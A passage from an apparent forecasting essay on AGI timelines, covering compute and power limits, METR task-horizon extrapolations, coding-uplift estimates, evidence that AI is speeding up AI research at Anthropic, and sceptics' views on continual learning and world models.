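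The connection between chips and task length is loose, though. Chip growth fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year just as the growth of the time horizon quickened. Better training methods explain part of this, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked, probably explains another part. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the recent pace partly to a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power this way can increase the amount fiftyfold without buying a chip. Once the share reaches half, the amount can at most double again unless total computing power grows. The essay therefore predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, although it also treats the current pace as evidence for a median AGI date about three years away. The November measurements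 don't yet show the slowdown, with growth still at tenfold a year.

Money is the nearest limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies could keep building past that point only by borrowing, selling shares or using up savings, so the pace would come to depend on what investors believe about future profits.

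Electricity is the next constraint. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of New York State. More efficient chips will offset some of the added demand for power, but even if they held growth in electricity use to 1.8-fold a year, AI would need about nineteen times as much power in five years as it does now. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and no country has expanded its supply nearly that fast.

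Training data also limits progress, because developers cannot increase the supply of human writing as fast as they add chips. Reinforcement learning gets round the shortage by letting models generate their own practice material, but it needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and poorly where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A shortage of data may therefore slow progress on work that is harder to check while METR's graph keeps rising.

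None of these limits implies a sudden stop. If chip sales stayed at today's level, the world's stock of AI computing power would still double in about 13 months, because recent sales make up so much of it. The next doubling would take about 26 months, and the one after that would take more than four years.

### Why the yearly chance of AGI peaks and then falls

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so a forecaster can only spread probability over a range of possible requirements. Each year of growth covers part of that range, and the more it covers, the higher the chance of AGI that year. Because fast growth cannot last, such a forecast gives a higher chance of AGI to each year of fast growth than to the years after growth slows.

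The table shows two more imaginary forecasters, C and D. They agree that effective compute will grow 6.3-fold a year for four years, roughly the product of 2.5-fold chip growth and recent improvements in methods, and then grow more slowly as money and power run short. C thinks AGI needs between zero and six tenfold increases in effective compute from the present level, with every value in that range equally likely. D thinks the same but extends the range to 12 tenfold increases.

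| Year | Growth in effective compute | C: running total | D: running total | D: chance that year if AGI has not yet come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.3-fold | 13% | 7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 6.3-fold | 27% | 13% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.3-fold | 40% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 6.3-fold | 53% | 27% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 4-fold | 63% | 32% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 2.5-fold | 70% | 35% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 1.6-fold | 73% | 37% | 2.6% |
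| 15 | 1.6-fold | 100% | 50% | 3.2% |

D's yearly chance of AGI rises at first because each year without AGI rules out the smallest remaining requirements and makes the larger ones more likely. It peaks in year 4 and falls by more than two thirds by year 7, because each later year covers a much smaller range of new possible requirements.

C's median is year 4 and D's is year 15. They agree about chips, spending and power, and differ only about how far away AGI might be. If growth had continued at 6.3-fold, D's median would have been year 8, so the slowdown nearly doubles the wait for someone like D, who thinks AGI is probably out of reach of the current boom. It doesn't change C's median, which falls before the slowdown begins. The same evidence about inputs can therefore support both "soon" and "much later", while making the years in between relatively unlikely.

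The timing of the peak depends on when growth slows, which is also uncertain. Large profits from AI could pay for several more years of building, and AI that speeds up AI research could make up for scarcer chips.

### From a working week to a working year

The time horizon lends itself to a simple extrapolation:

months = doubling time × log2(target length ÷ present length)

The number of doublings between two task lengths is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so going from one hour to eight takes log2(8) = 3 doublings. The target is a working year, about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times the latest measurement of a 40-hour working week, or 5.6 doublings away. That would take 23 months if task length doubles every four months, close to the recent rate, or 40 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AI would reach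 year-long tasks in mid-2028 or at the end of 2029, close to the range Hassabis gave in October.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and targets. The 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes is METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in May. The last row starts from an estimate for tasks that OpenAI staff gave to AI.

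| Present length | Target | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours, at 50% success | 1 working year | 5.6 | 23 months: mid-2028 | 40 months: end of 2029 |
| 40 hours, at 50% success | 10 working years | 9.0 | 36 months: autumn 2029 | 63 months: late 2031 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 1 working year | 9.3 | 37 months: mid-2029 | 65 months: late 2031 |
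| 16 minutes, at 80% success, on real work | 1 working year | 12.9 | 51 months: early 2031 | 90 months: spring 2034 |

Large errors in the target task length change the forecast relatively little. Raising the target from one working year to ten adds only 3.3 doublings, or about one to two years. The doubling time matters more, since a change from four months to seven lengthens the time in every row by three quarters.

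The choice of a year, or any other length, as the threshold is harder to justify. The intuition is that nobody can finish a year-long project alone without planning, learning on the job and noticing mistakes, so an AI that did so would have most of what people mean by general intelligence. But it is unclear what such a horizon means. In a January note, METR (2026) asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. METR has no tasks that involve a conversation with a human, so it cannot answer the question from its data.

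### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, while most paid work involves other people, unstated aims and results that no program can score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee who knows the project would get more done in that time. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their work rates much lower when people judge it as a whole than when a program scores it.

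The November results show the same weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports a similar trial at Epoch AI, which gave six leading models tasks from its own work. None of the models met Epoch's standard for employees.

Figures from inside AI companies show how large the gap might be. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how coding agents perform on the company's own research. The agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The 50% horizon for such work is therefore a few hours at most, at least ten times shorter than the working week on METR's tests. Success also varied widely by type of work. The agents completed 79%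 of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% success, where the gap is wider. By Naam's count, which Faisal reports, the horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. Those estimates were extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly by METR. The 80% level also makes real work look especially hard. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible or hopelessly vague, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

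Someone who believes in the trend can accept the whole gap and argue that it only causes a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. Some evidence for this argument comes from METR's 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, which found that horizons differed widely in length but grew at generally similar rates.

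Naam disputes this, arguing that the gap is widening because the horizon for real work grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. If that continues, the doubling time from METR's tests is the wrong number to put into the formula. A horizon of 16 minutes that doubled once a year would take almost 13 years to reach a working year, which is closer to the ten-year forecasts. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a growth rate, and the nine benchmarks in METR's comparison were also fairly tidy tests, so neither side has shown how fast AI is improving at messy work. We would learn more about when AGI will arrive from another year of figures like OpenAI's than from another year of METR's original tests.

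### Half the time is not good enough

Employers expect workers to succeed at far more than half of their assignments, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. On the same curve, the hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight hours has a 99% horizon of only 12 minutes. Its 99% horizon would have to double 7.7 times to reach 40 hours, which would add about two and a half years at the faster rate and four and a half at the slower one.

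The 12-minute figure deserves little trust because the extremes of a fitted curve depend heavily on its assumed shape. METR reported in March that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to the imaginary model, its 50% horizon would be 26 hours and its 80% horizon 16 hours, and high reliability would be much closer. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, since the trends for those two are very close. That too would mean the need for reliability delays AGI by a fixed number of doublings.

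Another possible answer is to repeat the task. Where a program can check the result, a company can run an AI five times and keep the attempt that works. GPT-5's results suggest a limit to this, because the model failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and repeating those would not have helped.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel evidently expected the trend to slow. In April 2026, when the best measured 80% horizon was an hour and a half, the institute asked when an AI would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The formula gives February 2027 with a doubling time of four months and September 2027 with one of seven months. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had covered more than two fifths of the distance to eight hours, measured in doublings.

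### If no finite length is enough

There is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. People who can run a two-year project can usually run a four-year one, given the time and money, so a system with the same general ability should not fail at some particular length. But if an AI's horizon doubles every four months, it stays finite however long the trend continues, so the AI never meets this standard.

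Those who accept an infinite task length as the target and still expect AGI soon must therefore assume that doublings get faster. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total. The total would be 20 months with a 20% reduction and 80 months with a 5% reduction. The argument for this speed-up is that each doubling requires less new skill than the last, because a twenty-year project requires little skill that a ten-year project doesn't.

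The measurements don't show how large the reduction is, or whether there is one. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has been faster since 2024, but with error ranges as wide as those for Opus 4.6, it is hard to tell a steady doubling time of four months from one that is slowly shortening. In its January note, METR pointed out that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model depends heavily on this choice. Changing this assumption alone moves the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it.

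## Whether AI will speed up its own development

People did most of the research behind AI's recent growth, with little help from AI until about 2025. Most short forecasts assume that this is changing. As AI does more of the research, researchers build better AI sooner, and the better AI does still more of the research. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes this feedback loop in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. Superintelligence follows about a year after coding is automated.

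Senior people in the industry take the idea seriously. Co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those who signed a 2026 joint statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told US senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave a 50% chance that such companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

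The feedback loop could fail at several points. AI might write most of the code without making engineers much faster, faster engineers might still have to wait for experiments, and faster research might only offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of the loop, which it updated in August 2026. The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, and its main unknown is how much effective compute that would require. The original version estimated this from METR's task time horizons. The project now sees large weaknesses in that method, because nobody knows what task length an Automated Coder requires and people disagree strongly about how much the doublings in time horizon will speed up. The August update added two other methods.

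They prefer the method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They estimate the present uplift and its growth rate, then extend the trend to the uplift they expect from an Automated Coder. They think this end point is less uncertain than one defined by task length.

The other new method uses revenue. Annual revenue at the leading AI developer has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The method starts from a guess at how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then works back to a capability level and a date. Readers of the update objected that wider adoption and generous financing can raise revenue without any gain in capability. The authors accept that revenue also depends on other things, such as the share of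 computing power a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views.

The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects governments to slow it down should therefore have a later median forecast. The assumption is convenient for a treaty drafter, who wants to know how much time there is if nobody acts.

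### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI adds. If this doubles at a fixed rate until uplift reaches 20, then

months = doubling time × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2x and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows other combinations, with times counted from August 2026.

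| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | 23 months: July 2028 | 33 months: May 2029 | 66 months: February 2032 |
| 2x | 15 months: November 2027 | 21 months: May 2028 | 42 months: February 2030 |
| 4x | 9 months: May 2027 | 13 months: September 2027 | 27 months: November 2028 |

The bottom left cell roughly takes the answers of Anthropic's staff at face value. The top right cell combines the upper end of METR's latest experimental result with a hypothetical slow doubling time. Two people can agree on the model and still give dates almost five years apart, because they disagree about how much AI helps engineers today and how fast that help is growing. Someone could in principle measure both now. The end point matters much less. Raising it from an uplift of 20 to 32, as the full version of the model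 implies, would add only three and a half months to Kokotajlo's result.

None of the nine dates is close to 2050. Even with a ten-month doubling time and an uplift of 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible, the date is January 2034. Someone who forecasts AGI for mid-century therefore can't rely only on doubts about the surveys and has to believe that the doublings will stop or that AGI will come long after the Automated Coder.

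There is a decent argument that these gains in programmer speed will stop. One reader pointed out that multiplying the output of zero programmers by any number still gives zero, so faster programmers don't show that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI will take over coding gradually, which makes uplift a fair measure of how much coding is left to automate. This holds if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones. But if AI could not help at all with one twentieth of an engineer's coding work, such as deciding what to build, uplift could never exceed 20, however fast AI did the rest. The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

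### Timing engineers and asking them

METR's 2025 experiment is the best-known reason to distrust engineers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. It randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's analysis of coding data from Anthropic. Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which have improved a great deal since.

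METR's second experiment measured an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR (2026) considers this result unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any work without AI, so the study lost many of the developers AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. A better experiment may now be hard to run, since engineers who depend on AI will not readily give it up for a study.

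Surveys avoid that problem and give much higher numbers. In September 2025, 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool within the company reported a median speedup of 1.25x. A few months later, as the forum user wunan noted, Anthropic reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among its power users. By spring 2026 the typical answer was 4x. The gain over normal speed (1x) had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project adjusts the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the last survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend.

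METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. If engineers always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. However, the surveys covered different groups and summarised their answers in different ways, so some of the growth may come from the change of method.

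Kwa counts code to avoid relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula gives a 2.8-fold increase in their total output (the square root of eight). The estimate changes little if coding and other research work are somewhat better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes.

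The larger doubt is whether a line of code still represents as much progress as it used to. Developers in METR's first experiment wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the true figure at Anthropic is 1.8, researcher output has only about doubled. People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5x for research work as a whole, but notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate implies a higher uplift for coding alone, probably above the 2x that Kokotajlo used in August.

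Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an unaided engineer would have needed to produce each day's work on OpenAI's Codex software. The estimated time rose every quarter to mid-2026. The estimates are noisy, and Epoch AI doesn't present them as proof that AI caused the rise.

### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

Faster engineers matter to the forecast only if models improve faster as a result. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. Newer evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points the other way. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks for the assessment.

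METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

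That guess matters most to the feedback argument and is the hardest part to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4x. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

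Human inventions can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic's position has changed quickly. In April it said AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its filing to go public, it told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

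### The forecasts after the METR report

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project replaced its August forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two milestones beyond the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it a strict version of AGI.

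| Milestone | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: median of October 2027 by the uplift method. Halstead: 60% by January 2030 | By 2027, if it comes no later than the Superhuman AI Researcher |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: median of December 2028 | All authors: likely during 2027 |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo: median of November 2028 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

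The August date for the Automated Coder is seven months earlier than the simple calculation gives, because in the full model the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the coding. The forecast gave a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. The dates are less exact than they look. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo expected TED-AI a month before the Superhuman AI Researcher, even though the Superhuman AI Researcher ought to be the easier milestone.

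Lifland's forecast moved furthest. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's. Apart from the model's inputs, Lifland attributed the difference mostly to intuition. Both now expect something harder to achieve than an Automated Coder in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much.

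Lifland and colleagues reason that METR's figures imply that AI alone brings the pace of AI progress to 1.7 times the historical one. They then estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Continuing the recent pace, with no further acceleration, gives a date by the end of 2027. Extending the trend in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulations that reach 1.7x by November 2026. The first estimate is important because it doesn't depend on the feedback loop getting stronger.

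But most of these estimates rely heavily on data from Anthropic, which is a weakness. Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven pace of 1.7x by November. A surprise that large could mean progress is faster than the model allowed, or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly drew the first conclusion, though they had not yet worked out why the model was wrong. METR's report is a good reason to move the dates earlier, but moving a median by years seems too much for one assessment whose best evidence outsiders cannot see.

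The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, moved toward a later forecast after first endorsing METR's findings.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and they can run only as many experiments as their chips allow. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

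speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI makes researchers work 2.8 times as fast but they have the same chips, research goes only 1.8 times as fast as it did before AI helped. To double the pace of research with those chips, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

The formula gives a surprisingly modest speedup for the Automated Coder. If coding had taken up half of researchers' time and became 20 times faster, the researchers would work about 4.5 times as fast, and research would go 2.3 times as fast on the same chips. That would be a very large change for one company, but not an explosion. The result assumes that AI helps only with code, which is already doubtful, and the two exponents are one person's estimates.

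The formula fits what METR found. For AI to raise the pace to 1.7 times its historical rate with the number of chips fixed, researchers would have to work 2.6 times as fast. That is close to the 2.5x that Kwa had estimated in July from counts of code. The match is mildly reassuring because one estimate used benchmark scores and the other used code, although both describe the same company.

In practice, the supply of chips also grows. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the same formula would raise the pace of research about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. Tadepalli cites this growth to dispute METR's conclusion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks this probably contributed. In that case, METR's 80% figure is too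 high, and Anthropic's pace depends more on buying chips than the feedback argument implies.

### Choosing what to try

The best way around the shortage of chips is to choose more promising experiments, a skill researchers call "research taste". The AI Futures Project estimates that top researchers' taste lets them get about four times as much from their experiments as median researchers do. AI with excellent taste could therefore speed up research a great deal without new chips.

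So far AI seems weaker at research judgment than at coding. Anthropic reported in April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". OpenAI's figures for research tasks and METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations support this. However, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, whereas much of a research leader's work is making choices that nobody can check for months.

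Tadepalli separately objects that superhuman AI researchers might not lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else. An AI company has endless material for practising AI research, because it can run the code and measure the result. Getting better at law or medicine may require data that people have to collect slowly from the outside world. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, not what would happen afterwards, so its report gives no reason to change their minds to people who already expected this obstacle before November. The objection affects the date of TED-AI much more than that of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

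### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Even if AI makes research much faster, progress may not keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the quality of AI software now doubles in 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on how much more research it needs. The table shows how long three successive doublings would take under invented assumptions. The last column uses Greenblatt's exponent, under which doubling the speed of researchers makes research only 1.46 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same.

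| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | If chips don't limit research | If the number of chips is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times as much | 12, 7.2 and 4.3 months | 12, 9.8 and 8.1 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9 and 6.8 months | 12, 12.3 and 12.6 months |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12 and 12 months | 12, 16.4 and 22.4 months |

In the middle row, progress accelerates sharply in one column and stays almost level in the other. Nobody knows which row is right, and a modest difference can determine whether AI research speeds up dramatically or continues at about the same pace. This is a large part of why well-informed people who agree that AI is already speeding up research still disagree about superintelligence.

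Kwa replies that both inputs are growing exponentially, the chips through investment and the researchers' speed through better AI. Standard growth models, he argues, then predict continued exponential progress. But exponential progress can have a steady growth rate. If the supply of chips grows more slowly in a few years, part of AI's contribution would only offset that slowdown. In August, the AI Futures Project also changed its forecasting model to account for the time it takes to train a new AI before a better method has its full effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast.

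Even a one-off doubling of the pace would shorten a ten-year forecast to five years, if that forecast assumed the old rate. If the acceleration compounds, the wait would be far shorter, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR could tell the two cases apart by repeating its assessment in late 2027. Anthropic's scores would be rising at about twice the old rate if the speed-up was a single step, and much faster if it compounds.

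## What sceptics say current AI still lacks

Faster research brings AGI closer only if it produces the abilities AI still lacks. Sceptics most often name four: learning on the job, modelling the physical world, reasoning reliably, and handling unfamiliar problems efficiently. They can fairly easily show that a given model is weak at one of these. To support a ten-year forecast, they also need a reason to think present methods won't fix the weakness soon, and several results from 2026 make that harder to argue.

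In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers predate the models and mathematical proofs of 2026, so they show only what respondents thought then. The survey also included no question about when AGI would arrive, so someone who expected a new method to produce it in 2028 could have answered with the majority.

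### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience without losing useful earlier abilities. Training sets a language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and these normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model can still use its context (the text available to it during a session) and any notes its software has saved.

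Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). A model helping him write an essay made bad suggestions for the first few paragraphs and better ones after he rewrote some of them. By the end of the session, it had lost everything it had learned about his taste. Patel compared relying on saved notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, because the notes leave out much of the skill. Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview with Patel, where he also gave his ten-year forecast.

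One reply is that better notes may be enough. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls Patel's complaint a systems problem rather than a learning problem, and predicts that better context management will produce something that feels like rapid adaptation by 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, says he thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. He says current AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples for each lesson, but that both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking.

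Patel's best counter-argument, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A company that expected to have a humanlike learner soon would not need to train in such skills one by one. This is suggestive, but training a skill once and copying it to every user might be cheaper even if models could learn on the job.

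Researchers can now measure the gap. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues gave AI agents sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with obscure labels. An agent that works out the labels early can answer later questions with fewer searches. They ran each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before every question, and calculated

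gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 20 out of 100 without memory and 40 with it would have a gain of 25%. The best system achieved about that gain by keeping the whole history in its context. Purpose-built memory systems did worse, and the most expensive of them gained under 9%. Agents often kept wrong early beliefs after feedback contradicted them. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the test, has since reported that Claude Fable outperforms the earlier Opus and Sonnet models on it, which suggests that general improvements in models also help them learn.

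Qin, Deng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for machine-learning research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). Five leading agents worked through series of related tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that remembered earlier tasks led those without memory by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. Memory saved time but barely improved the final results, as Patel would predict, though the tasks may have been too easy to show a larger benefit, since two of the agents averaged about 80 points without any memory.

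*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by the CLE Team, contains 120 professional assignments of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the assignments. But an agent that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of the levels and complete about 24% of the assignments. The scores are therefore weak evidence about learning. Later levels are harder, so an agent with a steady pass rate could still be learning, but only a comparison with a copy reset between levels would show how much.

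All three groups kept the models' weights fixed. Changing the weights during use might capture what notes leave out, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old abilities. Researchers described the problem in 1989. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* and has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another way to retain knowledge.

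Patel said an AI video editor would prove him wrong if, after six months on the job, it understood his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. A company could test this by running two copies of the same system for six months and resetting one every morning. On the evidence so far, current systems learn from experience, but much less than a good employee does in six months.

### A model of the physical world

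Yann LeCun is sceptical of language models because he thinks a system can't learn a world model from text alone. A world model, in his sense, is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. He argues that an agent can't plan without such predictions and can't act sensibly without planning. According to Kahn, LeCun's main evidence is that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot or a car that drives itself everywhere.

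In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers play board games at an expert level than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He reasoned, as Hastings-Woodhouse explains in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, that grasping and walking evolved over a far longer period than abstract thought, so those skills probably take more computation to reproduce. People may therefore overrate AI because it can easily do things they find hard.

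LeCun's claim is weakest when applied to every kind of agent. Since he made it in January, agents built on language models have completed software tasks that take people a week. Either those models have learned to predict what their actions do inside a computer, or the work doesn't require such prediction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supports the first explanation. In one maze game with moving guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

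A maze in which every action has one fixed result is much simpler than a kitchen, though. Robots still encounter objects that weigh less than expected, or lighting they have never seen. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a world model that adjusts to such surprises while it plans. This is progress on LeCun's preferred approach, but it doesn't show that language models can't lead to AGI.

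How much the gap delays AGI depends mostly on how AGI is defined. A system that cannot load a dishwasher could still do nearly all office work. That would satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not Metaculus's, which requires assembling a model car. Progress in office work alone won't settle whether LeCun is right, but a robot that did ordinary housework in unfamiliar homes, controlled by a model trained mainly on text, would refute him.

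### Knowing when it doesn't know

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks learn statistical patterns without firmly grasping the rules behind them. As a result, he says, they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data and state falsehoods as fluently as facts. He doubts that more data and computing power will fix this, so he wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which store facts and rules explicitly.

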